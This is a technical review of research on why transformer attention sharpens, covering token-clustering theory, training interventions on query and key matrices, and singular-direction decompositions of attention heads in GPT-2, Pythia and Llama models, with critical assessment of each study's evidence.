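√(ln(β+1)/β) · exp(Ct) + exp(−ct).

The second term shrinks as the tokens converge, while the first grows because β is finite. The bound is useful only up to times of order ln β, so doubling the useful depth requires roughly squaring β. After that, the tokens may go elsewhere. In a simulation with 2,000 tokens in three dimensions, they first gathered around a circle in the top eigenspace of VBᵀ, then clustered at points determined by the value matrix alone.

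The theorem assumes attention is sharp and derives that token vectors concentrate, so it can't explain why attention became sharp. It also requires B to be invertible, which an ordinary head's query-key matrix isn't, because its rank is at most the head dimension. The concentration may eventually spread attention out again, since tokens with identical vectors have identical keys and so receive equal weight (position encoding aside). If m tokens merge and a head attends only to them, its entropy is ln m.

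The LessWrong post *Part 1: Do Metastable Token Clusters exist in Trained Transformers?* tests an earlier and simpler theory by Geshkovski and colleagues, in which the query, key and value matrices are all the identity. The tests cover four sizes of GPT-2, BERT-base and two sizes of ALBERT, which reuses one layer's weights at every depth. Token vectors clustered in all seven models on every real prompt, and the clusters persisted over runs of layers, as the theory predicts. Token vectors in an untrained ALBERT did not cluster this way.

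Two other predictions failed. The theory defines an energy, a measure of how closely the tokens are aligned, that should rise at every step, but it fell at some step in every model and on every prompt. Learned value matrices can push tokens apart, which the identity matrix can't. The theory also predicts faster collapse in higher dimensions. In ALBERT-base, with 768 dimensions, nearly all pairs of tokens eventually had a cosine above 0.9, while in ALBERT-xlarge, with 2,048 dimensions, fewer than 30% of pairs did after 48 passes through the layer. *Part 1* attributes the difference to the value matrix's largest eigenvalue. The evidence for this is largely one pair of models, but a role for the value matrix fits the theorem of Alcalde and colleagues, in which the final directions depend on V as well as on the query-key matrix.

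## Training experiments that change the queries and keys

A head can be sharp with one strong direction or with 64, so counting a trained head's dimensions doesn't show what made its attention sharp. Changing the queries or keys during training is a better test. Gupta and colleagues did this and concluded that narrowing the keys sharpens attention. However, their interventions also changed the size of the logits, which explains the results better than dimension does.

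### Queries that spread and keys that narrow

Gupta and colleagues first trained 36 models without intervening. The models predicted the next character of Wikipedia text. Each had 4, 6 or 8 layers, four heads of dimension 64 per layer, and 4 to 8 million parameters. For each depth, they used four random seeds and three initialisations of W_Q and W_K: independent random values, two identical matrices, and random values in non-overlapping columns.

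The participation ratios of each layer's query and key vectors were tracked during training, and a line was fitted to each over 45 epochs. Averaging over the seeds gives 54 trajectories, one for each layer of each configuration. The query ratio rose in 49 of them, the key ratio fell in 50, and the difference between the two rose in all 54.

The keys narrowed only slightly, with an average slope of −0.044, compared with +0.14 for the queries. If these are changes per epoch, the keys lost about 2 dimensions over the whole run and the queries gained about 6, out of a possible 256. The keys narrowed less than half as fast when W_Q and W_K started identical.

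These ratios also pool the four heads of a layer by joining their keys into one vector, so the pooled ratio can fall even if no head narrows. Suppose each head's keys have 64 uncorrelated coordinates of equal variance. The pooled ratio is 256 if the heads' keys are unrelated, but only 64 if all four heads produce the same keys, even though each head still uses all 64 of its dimensions. Heads in large models do become more alike in this way. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the key projections within a layer align far more during pretraining than the value projections do. In Llama 3.1 8B, reconstructing half of the key heads from the others lowered accuracy on maths problems by only 2 percentage points.

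Gupta and colleagues computed the effective rank of QKᵀ, the table of scores for a text, separately for each head. They compared 36 seed-averaged layers from the models whose W_Q and W_K started out different. Layers whose keys narrowed more tended to have larger drops in the rank of their score tables (r = 0.84), and layers with larger drops in rank tended to have larger drops in attention entropy (r = 0.77).

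The p-values for these correlations are tiny, but they are calculated as if the 36 layers were independent, when the layers come from only six configurations. The correlation of 0.84 is also partly arithmetic, because QKᵀ is the product of the queries and keys, so narrower keys tend to make it narrower.

The effective rank of QKᵀ can fall without affecting attention, because the softmax cancels any component that all the keys share. For example, a score matrix with ten singular values of 1 has an effective rank of 10. Adding a component with a singular value of 20 that shifts all the scores in a row by the same amount lowers the effective rank to 4.1 but doesn't change any attention weight.

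### Forcing and preventing the narrowing

To test for causation, Gupta and colleagues trained the 8-layer model in seven ways, for 15 epochs and with five seeds each. In one version they narrowed the keys by scaling all but the 32 largest singular values of W_K by 0.05 every 100 steps and then renormalising the matrix. In another they clamped the key spectrum by resetting the singular values of W_K to their initial values every 100 steps. Two versions froze W_Q or W_K at its initial values. The "decoupled" version started with W_Q and W_K identical and rotated W_K once, early in the third epoch. The last version added a weak penalty on the alignment between the two matrices.

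| Training run | Attention entropy (nats) | Standard deviation of logits | Effective rank of QKᵀ | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 2.19 | 4.43 | 9.71 | 1.207 |
| Keys forced narrower | 2.08 | 5.41 | 6.03 | 1.227 |
| Key spectrum clamped | 2.29 | 3.59 | 11.13 | 1.216 |
| W_Q frozen | 2.55 | 3.59 | 9.35 | 1.220 |
| W_K frozen | 2.60 | 3.21 | 10.83 | 1.217 |
| Queries and keys decoupled | 1.74 | 5.07 | 9.92 | 1.212 |
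| Alignment penalty | 2.18 | 4.68 | 9.50 | 1.215 |

As Gupta and colleagues predicted, forcing the keys to narrow made attention sharper, while clamping their spectrum or freezing W_K made it softer. In each of these three versions, entropy, logit spread and rank each moved in a consistent direction across all seeds.

However, forced narrowing lowered entropy by only 0.11 nats while cutting the rank by 38%. That drop in entropy is roughly the difference between attending to 8.9 characters and 8.0. Attention also became fairly selective with W_K frozen. Entropy in that run was 2.60 nats, well below the average of 3.88 nats for uniform attention over texts of up to 128 characters. Changes in W_Q and the token vectors were evidently enough to produce most of the sharpening.

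### Separating scale from dimension

Forced narrowing also raised the standard deviation of the logits by 22%, from 4.43 to 5.41. The intervention's design makes this likely. In a random 256 × 256 matrix, the 32 largest singular values account for about 38% of the sum of squares. Shrinking the others to a twentieth of their size and then restoring the original sum of squares increases each of the 32 by about 63%. Any token whose vector lies mostly along those 32 directions then gets a longer key, and so larger logits.

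Clamping has the opposite problem because it returns the singular values of W_K to their initial sizes and proportions, which prevents W_K from growing as well as from narrowing. Freezing a matrix also prevents both.

The larger logits alone could plausibly explain the 0.11-nat drop in entropy under forced narrowing. A row with half its weight on one character and the other half spread evenly over 20 others has an entropy of 2.19 nats, the same as the average in the untouched run. Multiplying its logits by 1.22 lowers the entropy to 1.66 nats, a drop nearly five times as large as the one under forced narrowing. Real rows have other shapes, so their entropy may fall by a different amount.

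Two of the runs can be compared at the same logit spread, 3.59. The run with the clamped key spectrum had a rank of 11.13 and an entropy of 2.29, while the run with W_Q frozen had a rank of 9.35 and an entropy of 2.55. Attention was therefore sharper in the run with the higher rank, the opposite of what the narrowing-spectrum reading predicts.

Across all seven runs, entropy has a correlation of −0.85 with the spread of the logits and 0.29 with the rank. Without the decoupled run, which had a different starting point, the correlations are −0.89 and 0.56. Scale is therefore the best candidate for a cause in this table, but seven averages are very few, and logit spread doesn't fully explain the entropy, since two runs with the same spread differ by 0.26 nats.

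The decoupled run had by far the sharpest attention, equivalent to about 5.7 characters, and its rank was slightly higher than the untouched run's. This suggests that attention can sharpen a lot without the scores narrowing. The comparison is confounded, because the decoupled model started with identical W_Q and W_K, while the untouched model started with independent ones. When the two matrices are identical, a token's logit with itself is its key's squared length divided by √d, which is never negative, so attention starts out biased towards the token itself and others like it. The experiment lacks a control that starts with identical matrices and never undergoes the rotation.

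Separating the effects of scale and dimension would take two more runs. The first would narrow the keys and divide each head's logits by a temperature, readjusted throughout training so that the spread within each row matches the untouched run at the same step. The second would leave the key spectrum alone and use the temperature to raise the spread to the level seen under forced narrowing. If dimension matters, attention in the first run should still be sharper than in the untouched run. If only scale matters, the first run should show no sharpening, and the second should show as much as forced narrowing without the temperature correction.

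*What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?* (2026) used this kind of control to study how long a network takes to generalise. Holding the weight norm 15% above baseline delayed generalisation. Dividing the output logits by a fixed temperature then brought their scale back down while the norm stayed raised. Across a grid of norms and temperatures, the delay followed the scale of the logits, so the norm mattered largely because it set that scale. One could run the same test on attention logits instead of output logits.

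*Shortcut Before Circuit* (2026) explains that normalising the queries and keys to a fixed length removes the input's own length from the logits but leaves their scale to learned multipliers. These can still grow, so normalisation does not by itself keep the scale fixed. It also removes information, as *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* (2026) points out. Without normalisation, a token with a long query attends to the context more selectively, and a token with a long key has a stronger effect on other tokens' attention. Normalised models would therefore differ from ordinary ones in more than the overall size of their logits.

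One could also vary the dimension from the start by building heads with shorter queries and keys. *Attention by Synchronization in Coupled Oscillator Networks* (2026) did this for language models trained on children's stories. With queries and keys of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 dimensions, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was 9.41, 9.18, 8.96, 8.83 and 8.67, so the model with 2 dimensions per head was only moderately worse than the one with 32. Comparing attention entropy across such a series, at matched logit spread, would test the effect of dimension without intervening on the weights during training.

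### Public checkpoints

Gupta and colleagues also took their measurements on public checkpoints of larger language models. Six models had enough checkpoints to fit trends: GPT-2 small, three sizes of Pythia and two of SmolLM2. The queries spread relative to the keys in only one of the six, the smallest Pythia, and in 17 of 116 layers.

The way GPT-2 small trained may explain why the small models gave such a different result. Its queries spread rapidly relative to its keys during the first few percent of training, but then the keys spread out again and the gap shrank. Gupta and colleagues think their own short runs captured only this early phase.

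The evidence was stronger for a link between rank and entropy. In four of the six series, the rank of the scores rose and fell with the participation ratio of the keys, and entropy rose and fell with the rank. But this criterion requires only that both correlations be positive, which would happen by chance in about one series in four. Three of these four series come from Pythia models, which share a training recipe. In the fourth, GPT-2 small, the correlation between rank and entropy was 0.55, so rank accounted for about 30% of the variation in entropy. The two SmolLM2 models showed neither narrowing keys nor the link.

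Keys in a trained model can still vary along many directions. *Scaling Attention via Feature Sparsity* (2026) measured queries and keys in Qwen3-0.6B, whose heads have 128 dimensions, and found that capturing 90% of the variation in either typically took 50 to 60 directions. The keys took slightly fewer than the queries, but still far more than three or four.

### Replacing the learned projections

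On the selection reading, attention is sharp because particular features of the query match particular features of the key. *When Does Content-Based Routing Work?* (Basu, 2026) tests how much this matching depends on the learned projections. In the main task, a symbol appears in a 512-token sequence and again at least 200 positions later, followed by a value that the model must output. A router scores every pair of positions with learned queries and keys and passes the highest-scoring positions to an attention layer. When one transformer layer processed the input first, the router found the right position 98.4% of the time.

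Basu then replaced the router's W_Q and W_K with random matrices and kept the token vectors as they were, and accuracy fell to 2.6%. In the full space, the matching tokens had an average cosine similarity 0.154 lower than that of random pairs. Only the learned projections made them match, which is possible because the query-key matrix can pair one direction on the query side with a different one on the key side.

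Basu also found that 34 of the routing matrix's 128 dimensions held 90% of its energy, and described the routing signal as occupying a 34-dimensional subspace, but the paper gives no baseline. If energy means the squared singular values, the product of two unrelated random 128 × 128 matrices already has 90% of its energy in about 48 directions. In that case, training concentrated the matrix somewhat, but most of the reduction from 128 to 34 would occur without it.

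The task does not need 34 dimensions either. Basu built another router that gives each token a single number and scores a pair by multiplying their two numbers. When a bidirectional recurrent network preprocessed the text, this rank-one router was right 99.7% of the time. A query in this router can select only the token with the largest or smallest number, so the recurrent network must have given the matching token one of those extremes, and so done most of the matching. The number of directions a router uses therefore depends partly on how much work the earlier layers do.

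Routing accuracy measures which positions score highest, not how much weight they get, so these experiments aren't direct evidence about sharp attention. An extra loss also trained the router to give the correct position the top score, so its selectivity didn't have to emerge from the task. The random replacement shows that routing with these token vectors depends on these projections, but it doesn't show whether a few directions carry the signal. Testing that would require removing the leading directions from the routing matrix, or keeping only those, and measuring the accuracy again.

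A transformer can work well with random query and key projections if it is trained with them from the start. *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (2025) trained transformers with W_Q and W_K frozen at their random initial values. These models formed induction heads, matched ordinary transformers on retrieval tasks and came close to them on language modelling. The other parameters can evidently learn to produce token vectors that suit whatever projections the head has. A control model whose attention scores were the same for every input failed the retrieval tasks.

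Heads can learn to retrieve while W_Q and W_K stay fixed, which is a problem for any account that places the routing directions in those matrices. Xu's counts of 3 to 5 dimensions describe how the matrices change during training, so they don't apply to those heads. If attention also becomes sharp in models with fixed W_Q and W_K, as induction heads suggest, the changes that sharpen it must be in the embeddings and the earlier layers.

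### Attention that follows the evidence

On the selection reading, the sharpness of attention can also depend on the evidence in the text. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) developed this idea in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, using tasks for which they could calculate the posterior (the exact probabilities that the evidence supports).

In one task, each sequence uses a new random one-to-one mapping between 20 inputs and 20 outputs. The model is given some input-output pairs and must predict the output for a new input. Outputs that have already appeared are impossible and the rest are equally likely, so the correct uncertainty falls from 4.25 bits after one pair to 1 bit after 18. A transformer with 2.67 million parameters matched these values to within 0.003 bits on average. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible mappings, so it couldn't have memorised them. In another task,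 a similar model tracked the hidden state of a random process almost perfectly.

Agarwal and colleagues propose that the first layer gives each hypothesis its own nearly perpendicular key, and that deeper layers then narrow attention to the hypotheses that are still possible. Suppose, for example, that each of 20 hypotheses has a token in the text, the keys are perpendicular, and the query gives every surviving hypothesis a logit 8 above the others. Attention then divides evenly among the survivors, and its entropy falls from about 2.3 nats with ten survivors to 0.7 with two and 0 with one, without any change in the network's weights.

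In this example attention sharpens as evidence accumulates within a single text, whereas in Xu's account it sharpens over the course of training. These are compatible, because training may produce the gap of 8 between possible and impossible hypotheses, and the evidence then determines how many tokens are on each side of the gap. One can separate the two effects by varying the evidence with the weights fixed, or by comparing checkpoints on the same text. If a head attends to a single token even when the evidence supports several equally, its sharpness doesn't come from the evidence.

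This picture also differs from the narrowing-spectrum reading, because perpendicular keys are spread across many directions. Twenty perpendicular keys of equal length have a participation ratio of 19, the highest possible for 20 points. Attention can still be perfectly sharp if the query points at one of them and the logits are large enough.

The evidence that the keys are unusually perpendicular is weak. In the mapping task their average absolute cosine was 0.052, compared with a reported 0.082 for random vectors of 192 dimensions. But the average for random vectors in d dimensions should be about √(2/(πd)), which is 0.058 for d = 192, so the trained keys' average is only about 10% below random. *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025), a companion paper, gives this formula. In the hidden-state task the keys averaged 0.061, compared with 0.050 from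 the formula for that model's width of 256, which would make them less perpendicular than random vectors.

To show that attention narrows, Agarwal and colleagues map the cosines between queries and keys, which are diffuse in the first layer and concentrated in the last. Cosines leave out the lengths of the vectors, which also affect the logit gaps. The companion paper reports that the entropy of attention itself falls by 85–90% from the first layer to the last in these small models.

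A model could predict accurately without its attention narrowing in this way. In the mapping task, the possible answers are exactly the ones that haven't yet appeared as outputs, so a head could attend equally to all the outputs seen so far and lower their probabilities. Its attention entropy would then rise from 0 after one pair to 2.9 nats after 18, while the uncertainty of the prediction fell. Plotting attention entropy against the number of surviving hypotheses would directly test whether attention follows the posterior.

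Agarwal and colleagues trained a version of the hidden-state model without attention in its top two layers. Its error was 21 times as large as the full model's on sequences of the training length and 62 times as large on sequences 2.5 times as long. This shows that the late layers need to use information from other tokens, but not that their attention needs to be sharp.

The companion paper looked for the same pattern in larger language models. From the first layer to the last, attention entropy at the final token fell by 82% in Pythia-410M, 86% in Phi-2, 65% in Qwen2.5-7B and 31% in Llama-3.2-1B, but by only 5% in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which compresses its keys and values. In Pythia-12B it didn't fall steadily. Attention that narrows with depth fits the evidence-selection reading, but late-layer heads that always attend to the first token would also produce this narrowing. The paper varied the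 evidence by giving the models 0 to 8 labelled examples, but the three measures it tabulates for this experiment concern predictions and value vectors rather than attention entropy.

An intervention in the same paper shows why a correlation with the posterior isn't enough. In Pythia-410M, the main direction of the value vectors was related to the model's uncertainty, but when Agarwal and colleagues removed it at five layers, the accuracy of the model's uncertainty changed by less than 1%.

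Attention maps that stop changing during training could also be a sign of either saturation or selection. In the mapping task, first-layer attention changed little between checkpoints while the predictions continued to improve. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, give the gradient of the loss with respect to a token's logit as

∂L/∂sⱼ = pⱼ(bⱼ − Σᵢ pᵢbᵢ),

where bⱼ is the rate at which the loss rises with the weight on token j. Training raises the logits of tokens whose b is below the weighted average and lowers the others.

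This gradient is zero if one token has all the weight, which is saturation. It is also zero if all the attended tokens have the same b, however the weight is divided among them. A head with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 on two equally useful tokens stops changing even though its softmax slope is 0.21, close to the maximum of 0.25. Finding out why an attention map has settled therefore requires measuring both the slopes and the values of b.

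## Query-key directions found in trained language models

To find which directions in a query-key matrix a head depends on, researchers split the head's attention logits in a trained model into contributions from separate directions, then remove or change some of those directions. Experiments that narrow, clamp or freeze the whole matrix can't identify them. On a single task, a few directions often account for most of the logit gap, although the matrices have many strong directions.

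### Splitting a logit gap

The singular value decomposition splits the logit between a querying token x and another token y into terms σᵢ(x·uᵢ)(vᵢ·y)/√d. To explain why a head attends to token A and not to token B, one subtracts B's terms from A's, because only the difference affects the softmax:

gap = Σᵢ σᵢ (x·uᵢ)(vᵢ·(y_A − y_B)) / √d.

Take a head with d = 4, so √d = 2 and there are four terms.

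| Term | σ | x·u | v·y for A | v·y for B | Part of A's logit | Part of B's logit | Part of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | −0.5 | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Sum | | | | | 20 | 12 | 8 |

Terms 3 and 4 have the smallest singular values but supply 7 of the 8 units by which A's logit exceeds B's. If the row has 32 tokens and the other 31 all score like B, token A has 99% of the weight. Deleting terms 3 and 4 cuts that to 8%. Deleting term 1 doesn't change A's weight, even though term 1 has the largest singular value and supplies half of A's logit. So the directions that matter here can't be identified from either the singular values or a breakdown of A's logit alone.

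### The first results, in GPT-2 small

The method goes back to two 2024 papers on GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads with a head dimension of 64. Both study sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. For example, Mary and John go to a store and the text stops after "John gave a drink to", so the next word should be "Mary". Earlier research had found "mover" heads that copy a name to the output, and "inhibition" heads that stop the mover heads from attending to the repeated name. Head 9.9 is a mover head, and because numbering starts at zero, it is the tenth head of the tenth layer.

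*Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) studied how the inhibition heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 influence head 9.9. The paper split each inhibition head's output-value matrix, which determines what the head writes to the residual stream, into its 64 rank-one components and scored how strongly each feeds into the query-key matrix of 9.9. The score is ‖W₁W₂‖ / (‖W₁‖‖W₂‖), using Frobenius norms. The score was too noisy on whole matrices to pick out heads already known to interact, but one component of 8.6 scored five standard deviations above that head's average.

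Merullo and colleagues then set the singular value of one component at a time to zero and measured how much more head 9.9 attended to the correct name than to the other name. Removing the best-matching component generally cut this difference by 7–14%, although the effect was weak for head 7.3. The effects may be modest because each edit left the other three inhibition heads intact.

In a second experiment, which produced larger changes, Merullo and colleagues replaced the output of an inhibition head with a multiple of a single component's output direction, o. With one component of head 8.10, multiples of one sign made head 9.9 avoid the first name, and multiples of the other sign made it avoid the second, whichever name was correct. One direction can do this because, leaving aside normalisation, adding αo to x changes the gap between the two names' logits by α·oᵀB(y₁ − y₂)/√d, where B is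 the query-key matrix of head 9.9. This change is proportional to α, so a large enough α of the right sign can reverse the gap.

The direction o is therefore a query-side routing direction in activation space. But the edits changed the heads that write the signal, so they don't show how many singular directions of head 9.9's own matrix respond to it. The one-dimensional result also didn't hold everywhere. A head that detects repeated tokens used two components to influence the inhibition heads, and Merullo and colleagues found no comparable low-rank channel in the key-side case they tested. On a separate task, recalling an item from a list, edits based on the mechanism often raised the model's accuracy by more than 20%.

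Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, decomposed the receiving head's own query-key matrix, which splits each attention score into 64 terms. They ran 256 prompts and examined every case in which a head put more than half its attention weight on one token, leaving out the first token of the text. They treated the largest set of terms adding up to zero or less as noise and kept the rest, usually 20 terms or fewer and often 2 or 3.

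| Head in GPT-2 small | What it does | Singular directions used |
|---|---|---|
| 4.11 | Attends to the previous token | Mainly 1 |
| 8.6 | Inhibits a repeated name | About 6 |
| 9.9 | Copies a name | 12 that recur in at least 100 cases |
| 3.0 | Finds an identical earlier token | A broad set |

The differences make sense because recognising the previous token may need only one positional feature, while checking that two tokens are identical means comparing them along many directions.

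A count below 20 is weak evidence of sparsity, because the rule for discarding noise keeps few terms even when there is no structure. If the 64 terms are independent draws from a normal distribution centred on zero, the rule keeps about 4 of them when their total is one standard deviation above zero, about 9 at two standard deviations and about 15 at three. Basu's count of 34 routing dimensions out of 128 is also weak evidence without a baseline. Franco and Crovella found low counts on unrelated text too, which could result from either real sparsity or the discarding rule. Their better evidence is that the same directions recurred across prompts, and that a different but equally consistent set recurred when the head was not attending to the token.

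To test whether the directions matter, Franco and Crovella took the output of an earlier head and removed only the part lying along the directions that a later head used. The edits were small, generally leaving a cosine similarity above 0.999 between the old and new token vectors. The later head's attention score fell in every example they show. The model's preference for the correct name usually weakened too, and it strengthened when they doubled that part of the output instead of removing it. Some edits to the input of mover head 9.6 were exceptions, lowering its attention score but improving the answer. Other heads can compensate for a change, so the effects on attention and on the answer have to be measured separately.

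Most of these heads count as sharp by the paper's criterion, but they aren't necessarily saturated. In one example, head 8.6 gave a token a raw score of 28.1. Dividing by √64 gives a logit of 3.5, and the token's attention weight was about 0.83. The softmax slope at that weight is 0.83 × 0.17 = 0.14, more than half the maximum of 0.25, so a somewhat larger logit would still have sharpened attention noticeably.

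### When singular vectors match features

A matrix can be written as a sum of rank-one pieces in infinitely many ways, and the singular value decomposition is only one of them. Its pieces are perpendicular by construction, whether or not the model's features are. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) later examined when singular vectors and features should coincide.

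They built a small model that has to store 20 features in vectors of 10 numbers, with a head that should attend when one chosen feature is in the query token and another is in the key token. After training, the head's matrix had a single large singular value, and its two singular vectors pointed along the two features. They also proved a more general result for a head whose target logit is 1 when feature x₁ meets feature y₁ and 0 otherwise. The trained matrix has rank one, and its query-side singular vector is proportional to

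Σ_X⁻¹ x₁, where Σ_X = Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ

is a sum over all the features that can occur in the query token. If the features are spread evenly in all directions, Σ_X is a multiple of the identity and the singular vector points exactly along x₁.

Otherwise, the singular vector tilts away from the feature. With two features in a plane, 60 degrees apart, the singular vector points along Σ_X⁻¹x₁, which is perpendicular to the second feature and so 30 degrees away from x₁. This helps the head because the second feature can't trigger it by mistake. When Franco and colleagues spread the features about as unevenly as they estimated them to be in GPT-2, the average cosine between features and singular vectors stayed above 0.75, which corresponds to an angle of about 41 degrees.

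Equal singular values cause a different problem. If a head responds equally strongly to two perpendicular pairs of features, its matrix is σ(x₁y₁ᵀ + x₂y₂ᵀ). The same matrix can be written with (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₁ − x₂)/√2 on the query side and the matching combinations on the key side, so the decomposition doesn't determine which version corresponds to the features. In the paper's experiments with several pairs, every pair had a different target logit, which avoids ties. When a real head has several singular values close together, the subspace their vectors span is more trustworthy than any single vector. If a head has more features than dimensions, some features must also share singular vectors, as happened in the small model.

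The true features of a real language model are unknown, so Franco and colleagues tested alignment indirectly. If alignment holds and only a few relevant features are present, only a few singular directions should contribute to the difference between the attended token's logit and the average logit of the other tokens. In Pythia-160M, on the same kind of sentence about two names, heads known to take part in the task typically needed only 1 to 4 directions to account for this difference, and the number fell during training.

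This evidence is more convincing than the 2024 counts because it includes a control. Franco and colleagues randomly rotated the singular vectors while keeping the singular values, and the growth of sparsity during training disappeared. If the terms had no structure, the rotation would have made little difference. The largest contributions also often came from some of the smallest singular values, as in the four-term example, so a few dominant singular values can't explain the sparsity. However, not every head became so sparse, and the heads were chosen because they were already known to matter for the task. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) refines this kind of tracing for a single head attending to a single token, and reports that the signals it isolates can often be described in a few words.

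In *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a head as a channel gated by its singular vectors. A pair (uᵢ, vᵢ) contributes to the attention logit only if both tokens match it. How much the head writes depends on how well the attended token matches the singular vectors of the output-value matrix. They used a language model to label the top three singular vectors of every head in Llama 3.2-1B. In one head of layer 11, the labels for the second pair were about festivals on the query side and holidays and seasonal events on the key side. In one sentence, this head attended strongly from "pumpkin" to "Halloween", and setting that pair's singular value to zero weakened the connection. Another pair in the same head had labels about places.

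The edit is better evidence than the labels. Cho and colleagues warn that automatic labelling produces plausible descriptions even for random directions, and that one singular vector may combine several features. Many of the vectors they labelled scored zero.

### Finding the subspace of a chosen feature

Contrastive covariance, the method of Lee and colleagues, starts from a feature and looks for the directions that carry it, so it doesn't rely on singular vectors of the weights matching features. It has four steps:

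1. Collect queries together with keys that match them in the chosen feature, and average the products qkᵀ.
2. Do the same with keys that don't match, keeping everything else as similar as possible.
3. Subtract the second average from the first.
4. Take the singular value decomposition of the difference. Its leading vectors span the feature's subspace among the queries and among the keys.

Lee and colleagues applied this to Llama 3.1-8B, whose heads have 128 dimensions. They studied "filter heads", which attend to the items in a list that belong to a requested category, such as fruit. Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, had already found that such heads in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model work through low-rank subspaces of the queries and keys. Lee and colleagues found a rank-1 subspace for each of five categories. In heads that look up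 which box contains a named object, they found subspaces of rank 2 or 3 for the order in which the object was mentioned and rank 9 or 10 for the word's identity.

The rank of 1 is nearly guaranteed. If the query in prompts about fruit varies independently of which fruit is in the list, each average factorises and the difference is approximately q̄(k̄₊ − k̄₋)ᵀ, where q̄ is the mean query and k̄₊ and k̄₋ are the mean keys of matching and non-matching items. This matrix has rank 1 however many directions the head uses. The result for order is more informative because the prompts had nine positions, so the rank could have been as high as 8.

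The stronger test was to swap two keys' coordinates within the subspace and leave the rest of each key unchanged. For categories, swapping five dimensions moved attention from one item to the other much more than swapping five random dimensions did, but some attention stayed on the original item. For the boxes, swapping coordinates in either the order subspace or the word subspace moved part of the attention, and swapping both moved most of it.

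The shift in attention is a poor measure of a subspace's share of the logit gap between two tokens. If the subspace supplies a fraction f of a gap g, exchanging its coordinates between the tokens changes the gap to g(1 − 2f). With g = 10 and f = 0.4, the original token still leads by 2 and keeps 88% of the weight the two tokens share. With f = 0.6, it trails by 2 and keeps 12%. In a saturated head, a modest difference in f can therefore make one subspace look unimportant and another decisive. Lee and colleagues avoid this problem by also splitting the logits into parts for order, word identity and everything else. In their example, a visible part of the logits remained unexplained.

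The method requires someone to choose the feature beforehand, so it can't find directions nobody thought to look for. It also failed to recover the features' true ranks in small models where the features needed more dimensions than the head had.

### "Routing" as the asymmetric part of the scores

Jamil and Kapadia (2026), in *The Routing and Filtering Structure of Attention*, split the table of scores that tokens give each other into a symmetric part, which they call filtering, and a skew-symmetric part, which they call routing. If token 2 gives token 1 a score of 5 and token 1 gives token 2 a score of 1, the symmetric part is 3 for both scores, and the skew-symmetric part is +2 for the first score and −2 for the second. This differs from the use of "routing" elsewhere in this report, because it is a property of a score table rather than a direction in activation space or weight space. Both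 parts affect which token gets the highest logit.

Across 1,776 heads in BERT-base, Pythia-410M and three sizes of GPT-2, the symmetric part was usually larger than the skew-symmetric part. The skew-symmetric part had an average effective rank of 2.0 to 5.2 per layer in the GPT-2 and Pythia models and 3.8 to 6.2 in BERT. Effective rank here is the sum of the singular values divided by the largest, so singular values of 4, 2, 1 and 1 give 2.

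These low ranks are weak evidence that heads use few directions. The six texts had only 10 to 49 tokens, which limits the rank of any score table. The singular values of a skew-symmetric matrix come in equal pairs, so the minimum rank is 2. Any score table dominated by a single rank-one component will come close to that minimum. That component could even be one that the softmax cancels, as with the score tables of Gupta and colleagues.

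Jamil and Kapadia also removed each part from GPT-2 Large without retraining.

| Part of the scores changed | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 14.1 |
| Skew-symmetric part cut to rank 32 | 14.6 |
| Symmetric part cut to rank 32 | 15.2 |
| Skew-symmetric part cut to rank 8 | 18 |
| Symmetric part cut to rank 8 | 88 |
| Skew-symmetric part removed | 985 |
| Symmetric part removed | 12,034 |

The model evidently needs both parts, and the symmetric part needs more dimensions. But the size of the damage is hard to interpret. Tokens in GPT-2 attend only to themselves and to earlier tokens, so the half of the score table from earlier tokens to later ones never affects the model. If a is a score the model uses and b is its unused counterpart, removing the skew-symmetric part replaces a with (a + b)/2. Each edit therefore mixes in scores that training did not optimize.

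Jamil and Kapadia also measured the query-key matrices themselves, where the skew-symmetric part had 2 to 7 times the effective rank it had on text. *On attention heads and bilinear forms* (O'Desky, 2026) likewise found that the matrices of 9,512 heads in fourteen models generally have a large effective rank and are far from rank one. In each model, 76–99% of the heads were more symmetric than the average for random matrices, which agrees with the finding that filtering dominates. So a head that uses few directions on a particular text usually does so because the text's tokens match only a few of the many directions available.

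Those other directions may be needed on other texts. Jamil and Kapadia trained a 12-layer model whose heads had 8 dimensions in the first six layers, rising to the usual 64 in the last two. Its perplexity was 30.2, compared with 27.9 for the ordinary model. However, the narrower heads also had smaller value and output matrices, so the higher perplexity may have come from limits on what the heads could output rather than where they could attend.

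### Few directions in a head, many in a layer

Counts of 1 to 4 directions per head seem to conflict with measurements of whole layers. In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) collected 10 million attention outputs from the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, each summed over all the heads in the layer. The outputs' effective rank, by Roy and Vetterli's formula, was about 60% of the 4,096 dimensions, or roughly 2,500. Wang and colleagues consider this surprisingly low because MLP outputs and the residual stream reach about 90%, but it is far higher than the handful of directions that decide a head's attention on one task.

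Query-key directions determine which token a head attends to, while the head's output depends on that token's value vector. Head 4.11 of GPT-2 small mainly uses one direction to find the previous token, but that token can be any word, so what the head copies can vary along up to 64 dimensions even when all its attention is on one token.

The samples also differ. The prompts about Mary and John come from 15 templates and require the same few comparisons every time, while 10 million tokens of varied text require many. A head with one pair of directions for holidays and another for places uses both over a large sample, but perhaps only one in any given sentence.

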